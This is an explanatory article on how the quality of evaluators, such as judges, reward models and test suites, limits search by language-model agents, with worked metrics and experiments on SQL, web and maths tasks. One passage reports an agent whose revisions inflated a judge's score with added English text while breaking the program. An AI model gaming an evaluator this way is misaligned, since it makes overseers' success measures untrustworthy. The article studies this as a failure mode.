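# How evaluator quality limits search by language-model agents

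## What an evaluator does in an agent's search

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to work on a task. The model reads the task and an observation of its surroundings, such as a web page or terminal output, and writes an action. A program carries out the action, the model reads the result, and the loop repeats until the model writes an action that ends the attempt. The sequence of actions and observations is the agent's *trajectory*. A trajectory is *partial* while the attempt is still running, and one complete attempt is a *rollout*.

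Each task also has a success condition, which usually depends on the state of the world rather than on what the agent reports. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a flight-booking agent may end its trajectory by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, uses scripts that check for orders in the site's backend rather than relying on a confirmation page.

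Language models choose their words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same task often differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. Search uses this variation by having the agent try several actions, or make several whole attempts, and keep the ones that look best. An *evaluator* is whatever scores, accepts or rejects the agent's states, partial trajectories or finished attempts during the search.

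### One search on a web page

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) gave web agents a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far, anywhere in the tree. For example, an agent might start on the homepage of a classifieds site and have to find the cheapest red Toyota below $2,000, a typical task in their benchmark.

The search samples the language model 20 times and keeps the five most common actions, such as typing "Toyota" into the search box or opening the car category. It executes all five on the site and puts the resulting pages in a queue. While a page is in the queue, it has the score of the page it came from, because scoring it immediately would require more moving back and forth on the site.

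Next the search takes the page at the head of the queue and scores it properly. The evaluator is a multimodal model, GPT-4o, which receives the instruction, the screenshots so far, the previous actions and the current address. It classifies the page as a success, a failure that is on the way to success, or a plain failure. These answers count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and Koh and colleagues average 20 of them to get the page's score. A page of Toyota listings that drew 2 successes, 12 "on the way" and 6 failures would score (2 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 + 6 × 0) / 20 = 0.4.

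The search stops when a page's score reaches a preset threshold or when 20 pages have been scored. The agent then goes to the best-scoring page so far and commits to the actions that led there. If neither condition is met, the agent generates five new actions from the page, unless the page is at the maximum depth, and the search moves to the new head of the queue. That page is often on a different branch, so the agent resets the site and replays the actions that lead to it, since the browser's back button would lose the scroll position and any typed text.

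The search uses scores to decide which branch to expand, which to drop, when to stop, and what to submit. A page with a low score stays in the queue, but it is effectively dropped because the budget runs out before the search reaches it. A single wrong page that scores above the threshold ends the search, even if the right listing was next in the queue.

Other tree searches lean on the scores a little less. Monte Carlo tree search, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, picks in state *s* the action *a* with the highest value of

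Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Q is the estimated future reward of the action, the two N's count visits to the state and uses of the action, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so the search can return to a branch after one bad score. According to *TreeFlex* (2026), in most such systems the language model scores the partial solutions and a fixed procedure decides what to expand. *TreeFlex* lets the agent decide what to expand, so evaluation becomes part of the agent's own reasoning.

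Many systems need only some of the four decisions. The simplest search runs N complete rollouts and submits the one with the highest score, so it uses the evaluator's scores only at the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses a small trained evaluator in this way. *Mid-Harness* (2026) instead chooses among several candidate actions at each step.

An agent sometimes cannot return to an earlier state. Once it has placed an order on a live shopping site, for example, replaying its earlier actions will not undo the order. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree search for web agents, tries to detect such destructive actions. After one is executed, WebOperator invalidates all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. If a poor evaluator score helped select that action, the search can no longer backtrack and choose a different one.

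### Kinds of evaluator

The names in use describe partly what an evaluator reads and partly how somebody built it.

| Evaluator | Reads | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | a partial trajectory | an estimate of how likely the task is to end in success |
| Outcome reward model | a finished attempt | one score |
| Process reward model | single steps | a score for each step |
| Test suite | the agent's program, by running it | pass or fail |
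| Learned judge | a trajectory, as text or screenshots | a verdict or score, often with reasons |
| Oracle | the true result | success or failure |

The rows overlap. The value function in the Toyota search is also a learned judge, since it is a prompted language model. Process reward models can also come close to value functions. Labelling their training steps by hand is slow, so many teams have a language model continue from each step a fixed number of times. They call the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, as V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. A model trained on these labels predicts whether success is still reachable, which is close to what a value function estimates.

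The word "process" has a second meaning in work on web agents. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a rubric score of how well the agent carried out the whole task. An agent that finds the right product but is then stopped by a login wall can earn full process credit and still fail on outcome.

Two learned judges may also receive quite different information. In the comparison by Rosset and colleagues, a judge called WebJudge receives the full action history and a few relevant screenshots but not the agent's final answer. The judge from the WebVoyager project receives the screenshots and the final answer but no action history. Neither has access to the site's database. The value function of Koh and colleagues also lacks this access. They deliberately restrict it to observations because an agent in use would have no access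 to private site data. An oracle has that access, so it normally exists only inside a benchmark.

An oracle can also be wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the tests from CodeContests, a dataset of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. On 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one, and some machine-generated test inputs break the problem's rules. "Oracle" in an experiment therefore means the benchmark's success signal, including any faults.

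An evaluator can rank candidates against each other, or it can accept or reject each one separately. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use "verification" only for accepting or rejecting, but note that many papers also call rankers verifiers.

### Two factors

However the search works, the agent hands in one result. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance that this result is correct as a product:

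P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists).

The first factor is *coverage*, or pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula applies to a single task, and using an average p across tasks can give a badly wrong estimate. In Iyengar's example, a small Llama model solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

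The product is *selected success*, or best@N, which is the chance that the evaluator picks a correct attempt. The *selection gap* is coverage minus selected success on the same candidates.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 32 times on each of 100 command-line tasks from the TBLite benchmark. At least one attempt succeeded on 85 tasks, so coverage was 85.0%. A random pick from the 32 attempts was correct 42.0% of the time. Selected success was 54.2% with Qwen3.5-9B itself as the judge and 64.6% with the much stronger GLM-5.2. These rates are 30.8 and 20.4 points below coverage, and those differences are the selection gaps.

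Dividing by coverage gives the second factor, which is 0.64 for the small judge and 0.76 for the strong one. Picking an attempt at random already scores 0.49, because many tasks had several correct attempts among the 32, so the judges add less than these values suggest. A fair assessment of any evaluator needs this random baseline, computed on the same candidates.

Results on single tasks can be far more extreme. On a task that involves registering a machine-learning model, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts, but as a judge it marked 31 as successes, and its pick was correct 3% of the time. GLM-5.2, judging the same attempts, found the correct one every time. On another task all 32 attempts failed, so no evaluator could have helped.

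### Measuring the evaluator

An evaluator that accepts or rejects attempts can accept a bad one or reject a good one, and several measures summarise these errors. In the invented example below, two agents each make 100 attempts at the same task, and the same evaluator checks all of them.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct attempts | 10 | 80 |
| of these, accepted | 9 | 72 |
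| Wrong attempts | 90 | 20 |
| of these, accepted | 9 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 50% | 92% |
| Share of accepted attempts that are wrong | 50% | 8% |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct attempts that the evaluator accepts, P(accepted | correct). The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, P(accepted | wrong). Neither rate means much alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that an evaluator that rejects everything accepts no wrong attempts but is worthless. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, P(correct | accepted). It is the measure that matters most to whoever receives the result, and it also limits what extra attempts can achieve.

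*Pairwise accuracy* is how often the evaluator scores a correct attempt above a wrong one for the same task. It suits evaluators that return scores, but a rough version can be calculated from the table. The weaker agent's attempts form 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. The evaluator ranks 729 pairs correctly, ranks 9 in the wrong order and ties on the other 162. Counting each tie as half gives 90%. The same calculation for the stronger agent gives 80%.

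So the evaluator has a worse false positive rate and pairwise accuracy on the stronger agent, but much better precision. The false positive rate triples, yet the share of accepted attempts that are wrong falls from 50% to 8%, because precision also depends on how many attempts were correct to begin with. *Odds Law* (2026) states that acceptance multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the weaker agent, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. For the stronger agent, the factor is only 3, but the odds start at 4:1 and end at 12:1.

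When correct candidates are rare, even a very good evaluator can accept more wrong candidates than correct ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works out a case in which 1% of candidates are correct and the evaluator has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision is 47.6%, so slightly more than half of the candidates it accepts are wrong.

Papers use these terms in different ways. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) defines "false positive rate" as the share of solutions with a correct final answer whose reasoning is faulty. If the evaluator is the final-answer check, this corresponds to the last row of the table. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), a false positive is a decision to turn back from a state that was still viable, which we called a wrongful rejection above.

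The confusion matters most in work on code. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks with rather thin tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests, so one can treat the original tests as the evaluator and the larger set as the truth. Stroebl and colleagues did so and found more false positives from weaker models, meaning that those models' solutions are wrong more often when they pass the original tests. Iyengar used the same samples and found that the false positive rate rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication, though the trend is the opposite. Both results can be right because Stroebl and colleagues measure how often passing solutions are wrong, while Iyengar measures how often wrong solutions pass. The invented table has the same pattern.

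### The claim about selection

A common view in this literature is that the second factor, selection, usually limits search. Making more attempts raises coverage, often steeply, but does not by itself make the evaluator more accurate. Suvarna and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues with showing that the bottleneck moves from generation to selection once the pool contains a correct sample. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges for agents, makes the stricter claim that extra candidates help only if the evaluator can tell successful trajectories from plausible failures.

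How much an evaluator limits search can be measured by the points an agent loses when it has a correct attempt but a wrong one is selected. With GLM-5.2 as the judge on TBLite, the agent fell 35.4 points short of solving every task. It lost 20.4 of those points in selection and 15.0 on tasks where no attempt was correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of command-line tasks, the same agent and judge lost 12.2 points in selection and 43.8 on tasks where no attempt was correct.

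## What happens to search when only the evaluator changes

In the TBLite comparison, the judges could only choose among finished attempts. In a tree search, the evaluator's scores also affect which candidates the agent produces. To measure that influence, researchers keep the agent and search method fixed and change only the evaluator. They can add a known amount of error to an oracle's scores, which makes evaluator quality easy to quantify, but the errors are artificial. Swapping one real judge for another gives natural errors, but researchers then have to measure each judge's quality separately.

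### Spoiling an oracle's scores

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) is still the most direct test of what happens to search when only the evaluator changes. The agent was CodeLlama-13B, a small open coding model that is now several generations old, so the absolute scores are out of date. It wrote SQL queries for 400 English questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset, and short Python programs for 500 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K.

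Chen and colleagues compared three search methods. In *re-ranking*, the agent writes five complete programs and submits the one with the highest score. *Iterative correction* starts the same way, then has the agent revise the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if a program scores above 0.99 or if three rounds in a row bring no improvement. *Tree search* builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. The agent completes each partial program in several ways and gives it the score of its best completion. The search keeps extending the partial program with the highest score until it has a complete one.

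The simulated evaluator starts from an oracle score *s* between 0 and 1. For a word problem, *s* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. For SQL, *s* measures how much the first five rows of the query's result overlap with those of the correct result. For example, if a query returns six table cells, the correct result has eight, and three match, the score is the harmonic mean of 3/6 and 3/8, which is 0.43.

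The evaluator then returns *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise. At τ = 0.9, it inverts about one score in ten, so a wrong answer to a word problem can receive a perfect 1.

Re-ranking improved in a straight line as τ rose. On the SQL questions, every method needed a τ of about 0.8 just to beat the agent working without search. Tree search trailed the other two methods at 0.8 and below, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1, where the evaluator is the oracle itself:

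| Success with the oracle (τ = 1) | No search | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 62.3% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | 16.0% | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | 39.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% (100 problems only) |

Only some of these differences are statistically significant. Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which two methods agree and checks whether the disagreements are too lopsided to be chance. Iterative correction and tree search both beat re-ranking significantly on Spider, but only iterative correction did on Bird. No difference between methods was significant on GSM8K, where tree search was so slow that they ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems. All the significant gains over re-ranking are at τ = 1, so the claim that tree search becomes worthwhile at τ = 0.9 is based on the shape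 of the curves.

On Bird, tree search did worse than iterative correction even with a perfect evaluator. Iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed and missed 15 that tree search solved, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.15). But in 12 of the 25 cases, tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Early in a search there may be no correct completion yet, so the perfect evaluator scores every partial program 0 and the search has no basis for choosing among them.

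The widely cited 90% figure is easy to misread because τ is not the pairwise accuracy that papers report for real judges. When one correct and one wrong answer to a word problem are each scored with a separate random draw, the correct one scores strictly higher only if neither score is inverted, which has probability τ². At τ = 0.9, the correct answer wins 81% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and the wrong one wins 1% of the time. Counting ties as half would give 90%, but Chen and colleagues count only strict wins. For SQL, if the wrong query has earned partial credit, the correct one wins with probability τ. The same τ therefore corresponds to different pairwise accuracies on different tasks.

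The simulated errors are also independent of each other, whereas a real judge tends to make the same mistake on every program of a certain kind.

### Real judges on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues asked language models whether each program was correct and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. When CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs, its pairwise accuracy was 58.2% on Spider and 49.4% on Bird, the latter no better than chance. In 25 of the 50 misranked Bird pairs they examined, the model had given the higher score to a query that does not run.

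A simple fix is to have the evaluator run each program, score it 0 if it crashes, and otherwise show the judge the first rows of output. This raised CodeLlama-13B's pairwise accuracy to 83.6% on Spider and 79.6% on Bird. On Bird, the crash check alone accounted for nearly all of the gain. The improvement on GSM8K was smaller, from 62.2% to 70.6%.

The Spider results show what each evaluator was worth to each search method. The agent without search solved 62.3%.

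| Evaluator (Spider) | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned as a judge | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B + execution | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 + execution | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
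| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B + execution | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Oracle | – | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Within each column only the evaluator changes, and tree search goes from 55.5% to 76.2%. With any of the first three evaluators, all three methods do worse than no search. With the best real evaluator, re-ranking comes within 0.7 points of its score with the oracle, but tree search falls 8.7 points short of its own, so the errors of a good evaluator hurt tree search more.

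The table also shows why the 90% threshold does not carry over. GPT-3.5 with execution results has a pairwise accuracy of 90.0%, yet tree search with it does slightly worse than re-ranking. Of the two best evaluators, the fine-tuned model has the lower accuracy, at 88.5%, but the higher success rate under all three methods. The accuracies come from 409 pairs, so the gap between the two is about six pairs. GPT-4 did exceed the threshold on the word problems, with 93.8%, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the search runs because of its cost.

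One failure on GSM8K shows that a real judge errs differently from a simulated one. With CodeLlama-13B as both agent and judge, iterative correction solved 10.2% of the problems, against 39.4% with no search. When told to fix a program, the model copied it and added explanations in English. These shared words with the problem, which raised the judge's score, but they also stopped the program from running as Python. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the damage was smaller, partly because it sometimes scored the first program above 0.99, which ended the search before the agent could make the program worse. Execution results raised iterative correction to 42.2% with CodeLlama-13B and 48.4% with GPT-3.5.

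Using the strongest evaluator for each task, Chen and colleagues also examined the cases where re-ranking returned a correct program but a more elaborate method did not. They separated *discrimination errors*, in which the evaluator scored a wrong program above a correct one, from *exploration errors*, in which the search stopped before finding a correct program.

| | Discrimination errors | Exploration errors |
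| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative correction, Spider | 29 | 8 |
| Iterative correction, Bird | 9 | 8 |
| Iterative correction, GSM8K | 30 | 18 |
| Tree search, Spider | 17 | 11 |
| Tree search, Bird | 12 | 12 |
| Tree search, GSM8K (100 problems) | 6 | 3 |

In 15 of the 29 discrimination errors on Spider, iterative correction had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher. Tree search tended to commit to a wrong partial program once that program scored high. Evaluator errors account for 103 of the 163 cases in the table. The table leaves out every question that re-ranking also got wrong, including those for which the agent never wrote a correct program, so this is not the evaluator's share of all failures.

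Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking. On Bird, re-ranking took between 16 and 24 seconds per question and tree search between 263 and 405, mainly because it generates so many completions. The accuracy comparison therefore favors tree search, if anything, since re-ranking had only five programs to choose from and wasn't given the extra time. The evaluator also affects running time. When τ rose from 0.6 to 1 on Spider, the average number of rounds of iterative correction rose from 1.3 to 1.7, because a bad evaluator triggers the stopping rules too early.

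### Has anyone repeated this with newer models?

*When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) used the same 400 Spider questions but tested only re-ranking. Its new judge, a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 1.5 billion parameters, reached 56.0% success, against 54.0% for CodeLlama-13B and between 51.7% and 53.7% for four smaller non-reasoning models. The two-point lead over CodeLlama-13B amounts to eight questions, and Anjum reports no significance test. With a crash check added, the reasoning model and both the 7B and 13B CodeLlama models reached 58.3%.

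Anjum's results show that small differences in pairwise accuracy are a poor basis for choosing an evaluator, at least for re-ranking. The reasoning model produced better search results than CodeLlama-13B despite its lower pairwise accuracy (51.3% against 58.4%). Anjum then replaced the reasoning model's graded scores with true-or-false verdicts. Its pairwise accuracy fell to 34.5%, as expected when many pairs tie and ties don't count as wins, but the search's success rate barely changed, from 56.0% to 55.2%.

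No one seems to have rerun the full comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 study, alongside work on reward models, for the claim that more computation can make search worse when the evaluator tracks correctness only weakly. The 2024 study supports a narrower claim, that elaborate search does worse than simple search when the evaluator is weak. It always sampled five programs at a time and never tested what happens as the search widens. The survey's practical advice, to fall back on re-ranking or a small vote when the evaluator is weak, does follow from the 2024 results.

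### Swapping the judge of a web agent

Newer evidence comes mostly from web agents, whose tasks take many steps and don't produce a program that can be run. Koh and colleagues tested several evaluators in the best-first search described earlier. They used 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of shopping, classifieds and forum tasks that require understanding images.

| Evaluator | Success | Tasks solved |
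| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no search) | 24.5% | 49 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 28.5% | 57 |
| LLaVA, average of 20 answers | 30.0% | 60 |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 answers | 32.5% | 65 |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 answers | 37.0% | 74 |
| Ground truth | 43.5% | 87 |

LLaVA, a 34-billion-parameter open model, accepts only one image, so it had to judge from the current page without the earlier screenshots. The average of its 20 answers still did about as well as a single answer from GPT-4o.

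Averaging matters because the search uses the scores to order its queue and to decide when to stop. A single answer can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many pages in the queue tie, and one stray "success" gives a score of 1 and ends the search. The average of 20 answers can take 41 different values, and one stray answer changes it by at most 0.05.

Koh and colleagues report no significance tests. If we treat two rows of the table as independent samples, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The 12.5-point gap between no search and the best GPT-4o evaluator is then unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point gap between LLaVA and GPT-4o and the 6.5-point gap between GPT-4o and the ground truth could each be. Every row uses the same tasks, so a paired test might give a clearer answer, but it would need the results for each task.

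An evaluator could score higher than the ground-truth row, because the benchmark's success signal is 1 on a page that completes the task and 0 everywhere else. In a search for a cheap red Toyota, a page of Toyota listings and a page of garden furniture both get 0. The signal identifies a completed task perfectly and so stops the search at the right moment, but it doesn't help the agent choose where to look before then. The oracle had the same problem with early partial programs on Bird.

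The search rule is a further handicap. It replaces the best page only when another page scores higher, so if every page scores zero, the best page is still the starting one. GPT-4o at least sends the agent towards something that looks promising. An evaluator that detected real progress as reliably as the benchmark detects success could therefore beat 43.5% with the same agent and the same budget of 20 pages. Nobody has built one, so the size of the possible improvement is unknown.

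These results seem to conflict in one respect with the SQL experiments. With the same imperfect GPT-4o evaluator, Koh and colleagues' tree search reached 37.0%, while re-ranking, which chooses among whole attempts, levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts. Part of the difference is due to computation. When both methods used about the same amount, tree search scored 32.0%, only a few tasks ahead. But the tasks differ as well. A web agent can go wrong on its second click and waste the rest of the attempt, so leaving a bad branch early helps more there than in a query of a few clauses. Koh and colleagues did not measure their evaluator's pairwise accuracy, so nobody can place it on the scale that Chen and colleagues used.

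In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) give the clearest sign that a bad evaluator harms search by web agents. In their simpler search, the agent proposes five actions at each step, executes the one the evaluator scores highest, and never goes back. They ran it on 165 tasks from WebArena-lite, a corrected subset of WebArena, using either a prompted model or a trained process reward model, also called Web-Shepherd, as the evaluator. Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then scores each action by how far it advances them.

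They also measured each evaluator separately, by having it rank one right action against four wrong ones. The *mean reciprocal rank* averages 1 for a right action in first place, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. A random order would give 0.46. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the results were:

| Evaluator | Mean reciprocal rank (WebArena steps, text only) | Search success |
| --- | --- | --- |
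| None (no search) | – | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 0.60 | 24.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 0.91 | 32.1% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 0.98 | 34.5% |

Search success rises with ranking quality. With the one evaluator that ranked worse than random, the agent did much worse than it did without search. The agent completed 26 of 165 tasks with the worst evaluator and 57 with the best, a difference far too large to be chance, though results for the two Web-Shepherd models differ by only four tasks.

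The choice of evaluator also mattered with a stronger agent. GPT-4o solved 31.5% of the tasks without search, 26.7% with GPT-4o-mini as its evaluator, and 39.4% with the larger Web-Shepherd, a trained model with 8 billion parameters. The drop with GPT-4o-mini is eight tasks, which could be noise, and Kim and colleagues report no significance tests. Still, using an evaluator much weaker than the agent is risky at best. By their estimate, the larger Web-Shepherd also cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4o-mini.

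Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) quantify the relationship between evaluator quality and search performance in *Agent-RewardBench*. In their benchmark, a model picks the better of two candidate answers to one step of an agent's task. The benchmark covers perception, planning and safety, and every pair appears in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. They then used five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision) as evaluators in Koh and colleagues' search method, on 100 random VisualWebArena tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

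Without search, the agent solved 34% of the tasks. Across five data points, accuracy on the benchmark and success in the search had a Pearson correlation of 0.981 (p = 0.003). With so few data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.73 to 0.999. Even that interval does not account for sampling error in the success rates, each of which comes from only 100 tasks and has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points.

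The five evaluators also differ in general ability. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy, 61.4%, and the small Qwen2-VL had the lowest, 49.7%, but almost any test of visual reasoning might rank the five in much the same way. The result is therefore good evidence that a better evaluator improves search, but weaker evidence that this benchmark measures the ability that matters, especially because the overall score includes safety questions, on which GPT-4o scored only 39.2%.

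### A tree with no scores

Another way to find out what an evaluator contributes is to remove it and keep the search tree. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spend Less, Reason Better* with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions come from four datasets and require several linked facts to answer. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, limited to 10 searches and 4,000 output tokens per question.

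In the full system, the same model also acts as the evaluator. After each step, it estimates how much the step added rather than how good the whole state is, because models tend to overrate their own work. The new state's score is its parent's score plus this estimate. If a step adds nothing, the agent tries something different, and if the score passes a threshold, it writes an answer.

Li and colleagues compared this system with simpler versions on the same budget. The simplest has no tree, so the agent makes independent attempts until the budget runs out, then submits the most common answer. Another version has a tree but no scores, and picks the next state to expand at random.

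| Exact-match accuracy | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tree, majority vote | 0.344 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.381 | 0.268 |
| Tree, random choice | 0.243 | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.392 | 0.215 |
| Tree with step scores | 0.356 | 0.265 | 0.158 | 0.456 | 0.309 |
| Tree with step scores and budget rule | 0.402 | 0.413 | 0.186 | 0.552 | 0.388 |

Searching a tree without scores did worse than not using a tree, both on average and on three of the four datasets. Li and colleagues explain that random expansion spreads a small budget over many branches and finishes few of them properly. Majority voting avoids this problem because it completes its attempts and uses their agreement as a crude evaluator. Adding step scores raised the average by 0.094 over the random tree, but by only 0.041 over majority voting.

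This ablation changes more than the evaluator, because the agent also uses the scores to decide when to change direction and when to answer. Li and colleagues tried only one evaluator in the ablation and give no significance tests. The direction of the result does agree with the older experiments: if the scores carry no information, the extra structure does more harm than good.

The evaluator does not account for all of the improvement. In the last row, the evaluator stays the same, but the search uses its scores differently. It picks each state with a probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of the budget that remains. If two states have scores of 0.4 and 0.8, the search picks the better one two times in three when the whole budget is left. When a quarter is left, the power is 4, and it picks the better one 16 times in 17. This rule added another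 0.079 to the average, nearly twice what the tree with step scores had gained over majority voting.

Changes to the search method can matter even more on the web. The tree search *WebOperator* solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, while Koh and colleagues' earlier search solved 19.2% with the same model. Limited to 10 steps, *WebOperator* solved 42.7%. The two systems differ in too many ways to credit the 35-point gap to any single change, but it is larger than the 19-point gap on VisualWebArena between no search and search with a ground-truth evaluator.

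## How wrong scores on partial trajectories misdirect a tree search

Partial trajectories are harder to score than finished ones because the evaluator has to predict how the rest of the attempt will go. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured this with a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a process reward model from the same family. The correlation between a step's score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

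Much of the detailed evidence comes from maths problems like these, which are cheaper to study than web tasks. In these problems, a partial trajectory is an unfinished solution, and an action is one step of reasoning.

### Four kinds of damage

A low score can make the search drop the only branch that leads to a solution. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle whose goal is to combine 4, 7, 8 and 8 to make 24. Suppose the evaluator gives 82 to a step that leaves 7, 8 and 12, 80 to one that leaves 7, 8 and 2, and 76 to one that leaves 4, 7 and 1. Only the last can still reach 24 (7 − 1 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24), so a search that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps can no longer solve the puzzle.

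They also measured how often this happens when a language model, Ministral-3-14B, scores the next stop on a tour of 50 cities. At points where the shortest tour does not go to the nearest city, the right city had an average rank of 5.11. Keeping the four best-scoring cities dropped the right one 64.4% of the time and lost the shortest tour in all 24 instances. Keeping six dropped it 39.1% of the time and kept the shortest tour in one instance. This standard is strict, since a different city may lead to a tour that is nearly as short.

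Those figures come from averages of 16 scores per city. Averaging narrowed the gap between the top-scoring city and the right one from 20.5 points with a single score to 12.3, but it did not change the right city's average rank. Averaging removes random noise, which is why it helped Koh and colleagues' web agent, but it cannot remove a consistent bias. If the bias on any candidate is at most *L*, the proof by Qian and colleagues certifies a deletion as safe only when the true gap in value exceeds 4*L*, however many scores the evaluator gives.

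One remedy is to drop a candidate only if its score falls below the best candidate's by more than a margin calibrated on earlier tasks. Across three kinds of task and five search methods, this rule reduced model requests by 6% to 9%. It also raised the average task score by 1.1 points at the smallest budget, but the gains at the two largest budgets may have been zero.

Backtracking can recover a dropped branch only if the search has kept a record of it. A best-first search keeps this record in its queue. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and deletes the rest, so it can miss a solution. Some versions return to deleted states, but in the order the search generated them. According to Wilt, in *Informed Backtracking Beam Search*, this order often delays the most promising states.

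A score that is too high makes the search use compute on a bad branch. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, point out that a step can score highly for correctness without making progress, for example by restating the problem or listing its constraints. Their method therefore scores each step both for correctness and for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. It accepts steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be accepted, so that the attempts don't all concentrate in one overrated region. Backtracking can take the search out of a bad branch once later scores fall, but it can't recover the compute already used there.

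Cinquin and colleagues found that best-first search averaged 46.0% accuracy across 23 sets of maths problems, while picking the best of eight complete solutions averaged 72.7%. Misleading step scores are one cause of the gap. Another is that their best-first search stops at the first finished solution, so it never compares finished solutions. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as picking from eight but used more computation. Their Monte Carlo search used only the scores of finished solutions, which are the reliable ones.

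A false success ends the search, so the agent can't backtrack to correct it. In the tree search by Li and colleagues, the agent answers when a running total of estimated progress reaches a threshold, so small overestimates can add up to a false success. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and each step makes real progress of 0.1, but the model estimates 0.15. After six steps the score is 0.9 and the agent answers, although the true figure is 0.6. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems that are allowed to give up: wrongly rejecting a correct partial solution may lead to an unnecessary "I don't know", while wrongly accepting a faulty one may lead to a wrong answer.

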